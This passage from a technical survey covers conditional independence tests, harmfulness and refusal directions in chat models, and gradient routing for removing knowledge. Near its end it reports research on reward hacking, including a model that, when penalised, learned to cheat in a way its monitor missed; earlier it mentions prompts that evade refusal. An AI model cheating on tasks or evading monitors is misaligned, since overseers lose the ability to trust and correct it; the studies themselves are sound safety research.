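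A conditional independence test can fail because the conditioning variable Z can contain relevant details too fine to detect. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing in Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of Z, and let X and Y each be D plus independent random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, X and Y have a correlation of about 0.89, while Z appears unrelated to both. But the exact value of Z includes D, so X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Any practical test would wrongly conclude that they are dependent given Z.

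Shah and Peters show that every dependent distribution has a double of this kind. They round X and write its digits far to the right in Z's decimal expansion. If Z is 0.4173 and X is 0.62, the new Z might be 0.4173000062. The new data are almost identical to the old, so the test rejects about as often as before. But the new Z already contains X, apart from some independent noise, so X can't add any information about Y and each rejection is a false alarm. A test that keeps false alarms to 5 per cent on the double therefore can't reject the original more than about 5 per cent of the time.

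Ordinary independence tests avoid this problem because shuffling the pairs shows how the statistic behaves under independence. To test independence given Z the same way, the researcher would have to shuffle only among prompts with the same Z, but no two prompts share a value when Z is continuous. The same difficulty arises when Z is the prompt's text and no prompt occurs twice in the dataset.

Because of this, a successful prediction is weaker evidence in a conditional test than in an unconditional one, where a predictor that reliably beats chance proves dependence. Rejecting conditional independence may mean that the two representations share information beyond Z, or that the test missed some of the information Z carries about them. Failing to reject is inconclusive in both kinds of test.

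A test can still work if the researcher is willing to assume something about how X and Y vary with Z. Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which needs only fairly accurate predictions of the averages. The researcher predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − f(zᵢ)) · (yᵢ − g(zᵢ))

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).

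If X and Y are conditionally independent, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided that the product of the mean squared errors of f and g, measured against the true averages, shrinks faster than 1/n. For vectors, Shah and Peters take the largest |T| over all pairs of coordinates.

Shah and Peters show that applying a more sensitive test, such as HSIC, to the prediction errors can fail even when the regressions are perfect. Let X = Z · N₁ and Y = Z · N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, and the best prediction of each is always 0, so the prediction errors are X and Y. Both tend to be large in magnitude when Z is far from zero, which gives their squares a correlation of 0.25. HSIC would detect this dependence and wrongly suggest that X and Y share something beyond Z. The same could happen with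 two representations whose values both spread out as prompts get longer.

### False alarms from imperfect regressions

He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why conditional tests fail so often in practice. They studied the kernel conditional independence test (KCI), which extends HSIC. For every value of Z, the test needs the average of each kernel feature of X and of Y (the conditional mean embeddings). It subtracts these averages and measures whether the remainders still vary together among inputs with similar values of Z. He and colleagues prove that if researchers knew the true averages, they could build a test with a guaranteed false alarm rate and real power, so the difficulty comes entirely from estimating them.

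*Why testing conditional independence is so hard?*, a blog post about the study, derives the effect for the simplest features, X and Y themselves. Let δ_X(z) and δ_Y(z) be the errors in the estimated averages. The average product of the remainders at Z = z is

Cov(X, Y | Z = z) + δ_X(z) · δ_Y(z).

Under conditional independence the first term is zero, but the second may not be. Suppose both regressions are 0.2 too high on half of the prompts and 0.2 too low on the other half, while X and Y have a standard deviation of 1 around their true averages. The product of the errors is then 0.04 on every prompt. With 10,000 test prompts, the generalised covariance measure would be almost four standard errors from zero, although X and Y share nothing beyond Z. Collecting more test prompts would make this false alarm even more certain, and only better regressions would help.

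This is a particular risk with two representations of the same prompt, because both regressions use the same description of the prompt and are likely to make errors in the same places. In one simulation, He and colleagues trained the regressions on 200 examples and used 200 more for a test at the 5 per cent level. The test falsely rejected conditional independence 21 per cent of the time when X and Y depended on the same coordinate of Z, and 10 per cent of the time when they depended on different ones.

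A similar effect appears in photographs of faces. Earlier researchers had tested whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, helps to predict a person's age once the rest of the photograph is known. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5 per cent, suggesting that no single region was essential. He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch. Its age predictions were less accurate, and the p-values fell for every region. The photographs were the same, so the weaker regression alone had made the regions look more important.

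Conditional tests can also miss real dependence when positive and negative correlations cancel, as in the two-profession example. He et al. set the correlation between X and Y to sin(Z), which is positive for some values of Z, negative for others, and zero on average. The generalised covariance measure can't detect this dependence, but KCI can if its bandwidth for Z is narrow enough to keep the positive and negative regions apart. However, choosing the bandwidth that gives the most power may pick out the regions where the regression errors agree. This raised the false alarm rate when the regressions had 200 training examples, but in the simplest simulation 1,000 examples kept it under control.

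### When an embedding replaces the text

If Z is a text, researchers usually replace it with an embedding, a vector that another model computes from the text. In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) prove that this is valid if the embedding keeps either all the text's information about X or all its information about Y.

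They used such tests to ask whether summaries of German parliamentary speeches contain information about the speaker's gender or party faction that the speech itself does not. A language model writes the summary from the speech alone, so the summary should contain this extra information only if the model learned something about the speeches or speakers in training. The tests rejected conditional independence for both models and every combination of embeddings. This may be evidence of memorisation, but it could also be because the embeddings lost information about the speech that is related to both the speaker and the summary.

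Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, show how large the second effect can be. Let R²_X be the share of the variance in X, left over after adjusting for the embedding, that the full text would explain, and define R²_Y in the same way. Let λ be the correlation between the parts of X and Y that the text predicts but the embedding misses. If X and Y are conditionally independent given the text, the correlation that remains after adjusting for the embedding is, in absolute value,

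|λ| · √(R²_X · R²_Y).

This bias can be substantial even when the embedding seems accurate. Suppose the researcher's topic labels are right 95 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the two representations that report a prompt's topic with 90 per cent accuracy. Both representations miss the same thing, so λ = 1. R² is about 0.25 for each, which leaves a correlation of 0.25 after adjusting for the labels. With 200 prompts, a test would usually reject conditional independence, although the true topic explains everything the two representations share.

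Thams and Lundborg measured the bias in real text. They gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B 3,000 posts from online newsgroups and had it write a reader's comment and a summary of each post in separate runs, so the two are conditionally independent given the post. A sentiment score for the comment and a similar score for the summary had a correlation of 0.516. Adjusting for embeddings from two standard text encoders reduced it only to 0.215 and 0.232. Adjusting for Qwen's own internal states, averaged over the words of the prompt, left a similar correlation. The usual test rejected conditional independence with every embedding.

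The agreement between embeddings in the parliamentary study is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Simnacher and colleagues ran simulations on their own data, and false alarms stayed under control when the embedding kept the necessary information. When it didn't, the excess in false alarms ranged from negligible to rising steeply with the sample size. The data alone can't show which case applies to the real speeches.

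Thams and Lundborg propose choosing a tolerance for the bias in advance. If a researcher assumes that predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10 per cent higher than the best predictions from the full text, the bias is at most 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.091. Suppose the remaining correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02. The usual test strongly rejects, but a test that allows for this bias gives a p-value of 0.07.

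The tolerance is hard to choose. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers could calculate the bias because they had the model write 20 more comments and summaries for each post. A tolerance equal to the true bias worked well. With half of the worst-case bound √(R²_X · R²_Y), the test still raised false alarms almost as often as the usual one. The full bound prevented false alarms, but the test then detected only the strongest dependence. Comparing the embedding with a richer one can show that a tolerance is too low, but not that it is high enough.

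### Labels and randomised prompts

The most dependable approach is to condition on a label with few values, such as which of ten topics a prompt covers. A permutation test that shuffles only among prompts with the same label then controls false alarms. The researcher can also report each group separately, so that opposite relationships don't cancel out. Small groups give little power, and a group with one prompt gives none. The test accounts only for the label as recorded, so labeling mistakes or large differences within a topic can still produce dependence.

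Sometimes the data contain exact repeats of Z. Thams and Lundborg tested whether the politeness or length of a reply on the forum ChangeMyView is related to the votes it receives, given the comment it answers (Z). They had 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments, so they could compare replies to the same comment without embedding the comment. When they used an embedding instead, the estimates stayed close to the unadjusted correlations.

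Researchers who study a network can choose its inputs, so they can write biographies in which gender and profession vary independently, with a male and a female version of each text. The last term of the covariance identity is then zero, so removing gender overall no longer forces it to remain within the professions. Opposite encodings in different professions could still cancel, so researchers should still train a separate probe for each profession.

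Randomised prompts also provide a valid test when Z is continuous. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable if the distribution of X given Z is known. A program that generates prompts can sample from this distribution, even if nobody can write it down. Suppose the program takes a value of Z, such as the length or the exact mixture of topics, and fills in everything else at random. For each original prompt, the researcher generates a new one with the same Z, runs the network and records the new X. This X is independent of the original Y given Z by construction. With 199 replacements for each of 1,000 prompts, the test needs 199,000 extra runs of the network but no regression or embedding. Its smallest possible p-value is then 1/200.

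The result applies only to prompts that the program could produce, so it doesn't cover a trigger phrase that never appears in them. A rejection shows that the representations share something beyond Z, but that could be another common cause, such as a word that both respond to. To find out whether one representation influences the other, the researcher has to change the first one inside the network.

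## Harmfulness and refusal in language models

Researchers have changed representations inside chat models to test whether a model's recognition of harm is separate from its tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding one fixed direction to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and many researchers assumed that this refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two separately.

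### Two directions at two tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a state for each token at every layer. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens after the user's request mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues recorded the states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply begins.

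One study sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the last token of the request, the model's hidden states for harmful requests it accepted tended to lie closer to those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests it refused lay closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

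These mismatched cases are the best evidence, because harmfulness and refusal go together on most prompts. A researcher can only tell which of them a state tracks when the model refuses a harmless prompt or complies with a harmful one.

Each direction is a difference between two averages:

d = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests).

This gives the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The usual comparison is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Zhao and colleagues report a value of only about 0.1 for Llama 2. Two random directions would usually be closer to perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, as in the smallest Llama 2 model, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

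The harmfulness direction is also an average over many kinds of harm. A post about the study, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, notes that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* finds that subcategories of harm don't share a single direction in OLMo. It also notes that such directions can reflect superficial wording, as Devbunova's usual probe reflected prompt format.

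### What steering did to the model's judgement

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's state while it runs. Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question that the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical answers.

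| Request | No steering | Steering the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model represents a request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal. The claim about the harmfulness direction is well supported, because adding it produced "Certainly" rather than a refusal, so it can't simply push the model towards refusing.

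The second half is less certain because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. When the refusal direction was added on harmless requests, the answer stayed "No". The model's judgement may not have changed, but a push towards "No" would produce the same answer even if the model now judged the requests to be harmful. On harmful requests, adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This shows that the direction does push the model towards "No", since it seems unlikely to have made those requests look harmless.

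The answer is therefore a poor measure of the model's judgment under refusal steering. A reader raised a related problem in the comments on the post, and the reply confirmed that the experiment's "refusal rate" was the rate of "No" answers. A better version would ask the model to choose between two neutral letters whose meanings are swapped in half of the trials.

These language models process tokens from left to right, so changing a state at a later token can't affect an earlier one. If a researcher edits only the part of the prompt after the request, the harmfulness reading at the request's last token will stay the same, whatever the model has learned. Testing whether that reading is robust requires a change that could affect that token, such as new weights or a different prompt.

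Zhao and colleagues found that further training that made models accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal representation of harmfulness. For some prompts written to evade refusal, the refusal signal was low while the harmfulness signal remained high. They used the harmfulness signal to build a monitor, Latent Guard, which performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier. On one group of disguised harmful requests to the Qwen2 model, they report that Latent Guard detected 75 per cent and Llama Guard detected 17.8 per cent.

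### The angle depends on the layer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the cosine between the directions peaked around layer 12 and fell through layers 20 to 28. *HARC* describes the directions as tightly coupled in the middle layers and most distinct in the late layers. A claim that Llama represents harmfulness and refusal separately therefore needs to specify the layer.

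Qwen had no such peak. Its cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, rising modestly at layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at layer 28.

Chua and colleagues also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. Here, the harmfulness direction is the average state during harmful answers minus the average during harmless ones. The refusal direction is the average during refusals minus the average during harmful answers. The table shows the cosines for Qwen.

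| Directions compared in Qwen-2.5-7B | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the reply | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the reply | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the reply | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At layer 12, the refusal direction in the prompt is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction in the reply, probably because the model can represent the same concept differently at different tokens. The original comparison takes the harmfulness direction from one token and the refusal direction from another, so this may also explain some of its low cosine. A cosine of about 0.1 therefore doesn't by itself show that harmfulness and refusal are different concepts.

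When both directions come from the reply, they are much closer together. The cosine of 0.69 is striking because the average for harmful answers enters the two differences with opposite signs, which would give a cosine of about −0.5 if the three averages were unrelated and had equal spread. In Llama, the corresponding cosine was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27, so it falls with depth, whereas it rises in the other model.

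Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis on Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 and concluded that all five model families share the same overall structure. However, they compared the families at layers chosen by a score that is higher when the cosine between harmfulness and refusal is lower, which makes a separation easier to find. Even at these layers, they found the prompt directions most entangled in Mistral and Qwen. This fits poorly with their description of Qwen's directions as decoupled across most of the network.

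Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied longer conversations with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They computed the harmfulness direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched by topic so that subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the topic. As a proxy for refusal, they used the difference between conversations in which the model eventually produced harmful content and those in which it didn't. The cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and this proxy was weak in all three models.

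Husieva and Alvarez also computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of three sets of conversations. These directions were again far from parallel, with only low to moderate cosines, although a direction from one set could often identify harmful conversations in another. They state that their analysis is correlational and doesn't establish causes.

### Why right angles don't mean independence

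Suppose a researcher reads a state x along two directions u and v, which gives the numbers uᵀx and vᵀx. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, then

Cov(uᵀx, vᵀx) = uᵀΣv.

The angle between the directions depends on uᵀv, which doesn't involve Σ. A right angle implies zero covariance only in special cases, such as when every coordinate has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.

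With two coordinates, let

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1], u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1).

The directions u and v are at right angles, since uᵀv = 0, but their readings have a correlation of 0.9, because uᵀΣv = 0.9 and both readings have a variance of 1. Each reading therefore accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in the other. If the data are Gaussian, the two readings share about 1.2 bits of information.

In the same data, the readings along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also at right angles, are uncorrelated. So are the readings along (1, 0) and (−0.9, 1), which are 132 degrees apart.

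For harmfulness and refusal, the formula needs one change because the readings come from different tokens. Σ becomes the matrix of covariances between the state at one token and the state at the other. The way researchers extract the directions then makes a positive correlation likely. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the harmful and harmless averages at the two tokens, before rescaling to length 1. The average reading along d₁ is higher for harmful prompts by exactly ‖d₁‖, and the average reading along d₂ is higher by ‖d₂‖. If a share p of the prompts is harmful,

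Cov(reading 1, reading 2) = (average covariance within the two groups) + p(1 − p) · ‖d₁‖ · ‖d₂‖.

The last term is always positive, whatever the angle between d₁ and d₂, so harmfulness can make the two readings correlate just as a shared topic can. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, each reading has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group means differ by 3 on both readings. Even if the readings are unrelated within each group, their overall correlation is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

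The angle also depends on the coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, point out that an invertible linear map preserves all the information in a representation, and every score a linear probe could compute from it, but can change the angles. In their example, S and N are independent normal variables and the representation is

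X = (S + aN, N).

With a = 0, a probe reads S along (1, 0) and N along (0, 1), which are at right angles. With a = 1, it has to read S along (1, −1), which is 135 degrees from (0, 1). S and N are as independent as before, and both are still perfectly readable. For any two directions that aren't parallel, some invertible map puts them at right angles.

Jin and colleagues use this to criticise a common way of counting the directions that represent a concept, which is to delete one probe direction after another until no probe works. The procedure removes one direction when a = 0 and two for any other value of a, although S is always a single variable. In simulations, it stopped after one deletion in all 20 runs on the original coordinates, but made at least two deletions in all 20 runs for each of the five nonzero values of a.

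Angles between directions in a network don't measure shared information, but there is fair reason to report them in a study of steering. The network's own coordinates are arguably not arbitrary, because its later layers rescale each state by its overall size and researchers steer by adding vectors of a chosen length. Angles can therefore affect what an intervention does.

### Representational independence

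In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested whether perpendicular directions are independent under intervention. If directions λ and μ are perpendicular, deleting the part of a state that lies along μ leaves the reading along λ unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still mix the two. For example, suppose a and b are the readings along μ and λ, and a later layer adds ReLU(a) to b. If a = 2 and b = 1, the new b is 3, but deleting a first would leave b at 1.

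Researchers searched for a direction that influences refusal but is orthogonal to the standard refusal direction, then deleted each in turn on 128 instructions. Deleting either one weakened the other in later layers, so orthogonality was not enough to ensure even causal separation.

They propose a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

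cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ).

Here "x without μ" is the state after deleting μ at that layer and all earlier layers. The condition requires that deleting one direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present. The condition doesn't directly measure whether the other direction still has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

Taken literally, the condition is almost impossible to meet. Deleting μ shortens the state, so its cosine with a perpendicular λ rises even though its component along λ hasn't changed. If the state had a cosine of 0.3 with μ, the increase is about 5 per cent. Wollschläger and colleagues penalise changes in the cosines during their search instead of requiring exact equality. On Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that closely satisfied the condition with respect to the standard direction. They then found further directions,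 each trained to be independent of all the earlier ones.

Representational independence improves on measuring angles because it covers nonlinear effects in later layers. But it doesn't imply statistical independence. Two perpendicular coordinates that hold copies of the same number would pass the test if no later layer connected them. The penalty also covers only the last token of harmful instructions, so two directions could pass and still interact on other inputs.

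### Steering one concept and measuring others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether representations that look separate can be changed separately. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar and labelled each with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

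One study compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each method's score was the strongest correlation between a concept and any single probe output or feature, averaged over the concepts. The probes scored highest until the concepts became almost perfectly correlated in the training data, and their scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5. Each probe predicted its own concept accurately and the other concepts only at chance. Most autoencoder features were also informative about just one concept, although a concept was often spread over about ten features.

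By these measures, the concepts were well separated. Mueller and colleagues then steered the autoencoder features, setting the best feature for a concept to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the target| / (sum of |changes| in the values of the other three concepts).

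Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the kinds of autoencoder in the main results. A score below 1 means that the unrelated values together changed more than the target did. There are seven to nine unrelated values, so at a score of 0.29 each changed, on average, roughly 40 to 50 per cent as much as the target, which is a large side effect. Some individual concepts scored much higher, up to 1.29.

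Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or higher in every setting. This doesn't show that each feature controls only its own concept. Suppose steering feature A raises concept A by 2 and concept B by 1, while steering feature B raises concept A by 1 and concept B by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, which is the sum of the separate effects, even though each feature affects both concepts. The order test in *Rule vs. Consequence* has the same weakness, because additive effects come out the same in either order.

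The side effects may partly come from the method. Steering at five times the highest observed value takes the model far outside its normal range, and the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and also tried choosing features by their estimated effect. Their small models and simple sentences made the setting favourable, but good probe scores still failed to predict selective steering. We therefore can't assume selective steering will work for harmfulness and refusal, which are far more closely related than tense and domain.

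### Is safety a distinct subspace?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether safety as a whole occupies its own subspace, a set of directions that a developer could protect or filter. The researchers took five Llama and Qwen models and found the strongest directions in the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment training. They then trained the aligned models further, either on maths problems or on examples of unsafe behaviour, and compared the new weight changes with those directions.

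About equal shares of the changes from training on maths and from training on unsafe examples lay in the alignment directions. For either kind of training, keeping only that share of the change preserved more of the training's effect than keeping an equally large random part. When the training data mixed maths and unsafe examples, removing the alignment directions reduced both harmful behaviour and maths ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general and are not specific to safety.

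They also measured the overlap between the main directions of different weight changes. If the columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions,

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. For random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, its expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d, or about 0.02 for two sets of 100 directions out of 4,096. Every pair overlapped more than this expected value. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the maths change and the unsafe change, exceeding the overlap between the unsafe change and alignment.

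Similarly, the internal states for two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with the states for maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues take this as evidence that models have no distinct safety subspace in their states either, and conclude that safety "is not linearly separable". The overlap measure can't establish that, because two groups of states can overlap completely and still be linearly separable. If harmless prompts all have the state (−1, 0) and harmful prompts all have (1, 0), both groups span the same line, so the overlap is 1, but a linear probe separates them perfectly. The main directions of a set of states mostly reflect whatever varies most, or the average state if it isn't subtracted, so a small but reliable difference between harmful and harmless prompts would hardly affect them.

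So this study doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose harmfulness direction is a difference between averages. It is good evidence against the stronger claim that developers can protect safety by filtering a few directions in weight space without affecting anything else. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) also finds that directions relevant to safety are intertwined with unrelated concepts. It proposes building a safety subspace explicitly from autoencoder features instead of relying on ordinary fine-tuning to find one.

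### Which kind of separation does the evidence support?

The evidence doesn't support statistical independence between harmfulness and refusal, because both readings are higher on average for harmful prompts, as expected. Zhao and colleagues say only that the two are "not always correlated".

It also does not show that a class of predictors fails to infer one reading from the other. None of these studies reports training a probe to do this, and on ordinary prompts even a linear probe would probably succeed. A more interesting test would be whether the harmfulness reading still helps to predict refusal when harmfulness is held fixed, using only harmful or only harmless requests.

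The evidence moderately supports a one-way causal separation. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes models refuse, so refusal isn't causally separate from harmfulness. But the mismatched requests and the further training suggest that refusal can change while the recognition of harm stays largely intact. This is the only separation that a monitor reading harmfulness needs.

Developers may still want the harmfulness and refusal directions to be more closely connected. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to make harmful prompts produce high readings on both. The cosine between the directions rose markedly in the trained layers and stayed higher in later layers. The separation that researchers measured in the original models therefore depends on the particular weights, and anyone relying on it would have to test it again after any further training.

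## Networks trained to isolate or remove knowledge

Although nobody designed chat models to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, some researchers do build separation into a network. They train different kinds of knowledge into different parts, or remove knowledge after training, and then test whether they succeeded. Knowledge here means what a network has learned about the world, such as what a church looks like, not information about the current input. A language model with no remaining knowledge of virology may still encode every word of a virology question in its internal states.

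### A code split between digits

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which examples. One of their networks was an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits to 32 numbers and rebuilt the images from them. They wanted the top 16 numbers to encode only the digits 0–4 and the bottom 16 only 5–9.

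Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Gradient routing blocks some of them. Let h be one of the 32 numbers and let m be 0 or 1. The encoder passes on

h′ = m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but counts as a constant when the gradients are calculated. The value of h′ is always h, so the output doesn't change. But the derivative of h′ with respect to h is m, so when m = 0 the reconstruction error can't change the encoder through that number. For images of 0–4, m is 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, and for 5–9 it is the other way round.

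This doesn't guarantee a split, because the encoder's earlier layers feed both halves. Cloud and colleagues therefore added one penalty on the absolute size of the 32 numbers and another on correlations between the halves. For an image of a 3, the reconstruction error doesn't directly train the bottom half, while the size penalty pushes its values towards zero.

To test the result, they trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Training this decoder didn't change the encoder, so the encoder couldn't learn to defeat it the way encoders in the tweet experiments learned to defeat their adversaries. The table shows the average error per pixel for several ways of training the autoencoder.

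| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only on 5–9, with a size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Only on 5–9, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the new decoder rebuilt 5–9 well but produced almost the same image for every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its success on 5–9 is a positive control, because it shows that the decoder could learn from the bottom half of the code. With routing but no penalties, the error was 0.32 on both groups. The bottom half should have encoded 5–9, so the decoder had probably failed to train, and its error on 0–4 was not evidence of isolation. When Cloud and colleagues repeated this version with a separate main decoder for each group, the errors were 0.09 and 0.08, which showed that the bottom half held information about both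 groups.

The two halves are still dependent even after the successful split. The bottom half shows whether a digit is in 5–9, because the new decoder draws a recognisable digit if it is and a near-constant image if it isn't. The top half shows the same thing, with the outcomes reversed. Since the two groups are about equally common, the halves share about 1 bit. The penalty in the seabed model allowed the same kind of dependence.

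The autoencoder trained only on 5–9 without a penalty still encoded information about 0–4. A new decoder rebuilt 0–4 from its code as accurately as 5–9, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Leaving examples out of training therefore doesn't keep information about them out of a representation. In this case, gradient routing removed more information about 0–4 than leaving those digits out of training did.

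### Deletable parts in language models

Researchers use gradient routing to confine knowledge of a subject to a small part of a network and then delete that part. Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. At first, the deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than those of virology text. After brief training on web text and then on two virology documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

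Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the gradients of the weights directly, which blocks more of the paths through which information about a subject can reach the rest of the network. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. After deleting these, they retrained the whole network on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

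This took 350 steps. A model that had never trained on articles labelled as biology needed 325, and one that had also missed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 350. A model that was made to unlearn the unwanted subject after training recovered in only 50 steps. The unlearning method, RMU, corrupts the internal states for that subject.

Shilov and colleagues also tested the effect of missing labels. They trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled and routing the rest of the Spanish. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the rest of the network.

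The likely explanation is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned Spanish features from labelled examples, those features also help predict unlabelled Spanish, so the rest of the network has less to learn. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text produced relatively larger gradients in the reserved part than in the rest.

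Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and gave each restricted subject its own module. They scored performance as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. In an experiment with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.61 on one topic with that topic's module switched off, and a model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65. The second model probably scored this high because much of what helps to predict one children's story helps with others.

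The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and restricted four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing modules worked about as well as training on filtered data, both before and after an attacker fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens of a removed subject. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge of a subject after training. When only half of the training data had labels, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because the filtered models had learned about those subjects from the unlabelled half.

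The gap between ordinary models and models with a subject removed widened with model size. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out that the gap is a relative measure and that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They also state that Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They added two sets of neurons to a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on arithmetic puzzles. A monitor that could detect only one kind of cheating flagged some attempts, which then updated only one of the sets. Before they deleted that set, the model cheated in the detectable way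 on up to 38 per cent of attempts, but afterwards it hardly cheated at all. When they penalised flagged attempts instead, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so about 26 per cent of the time.

Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work, half of which contained cheating. After they deleted the first set of added neurons, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. With the same prompt, the original model and a model trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30 per cent. The deletion can't have removed the ability to cheat, because the method keeps the original weights frozen, and removing the second set of neurons too would restore the original model. They present the result only as evidence that the method reduces a model's propensity to cheat.

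### Image classifiers with intact features

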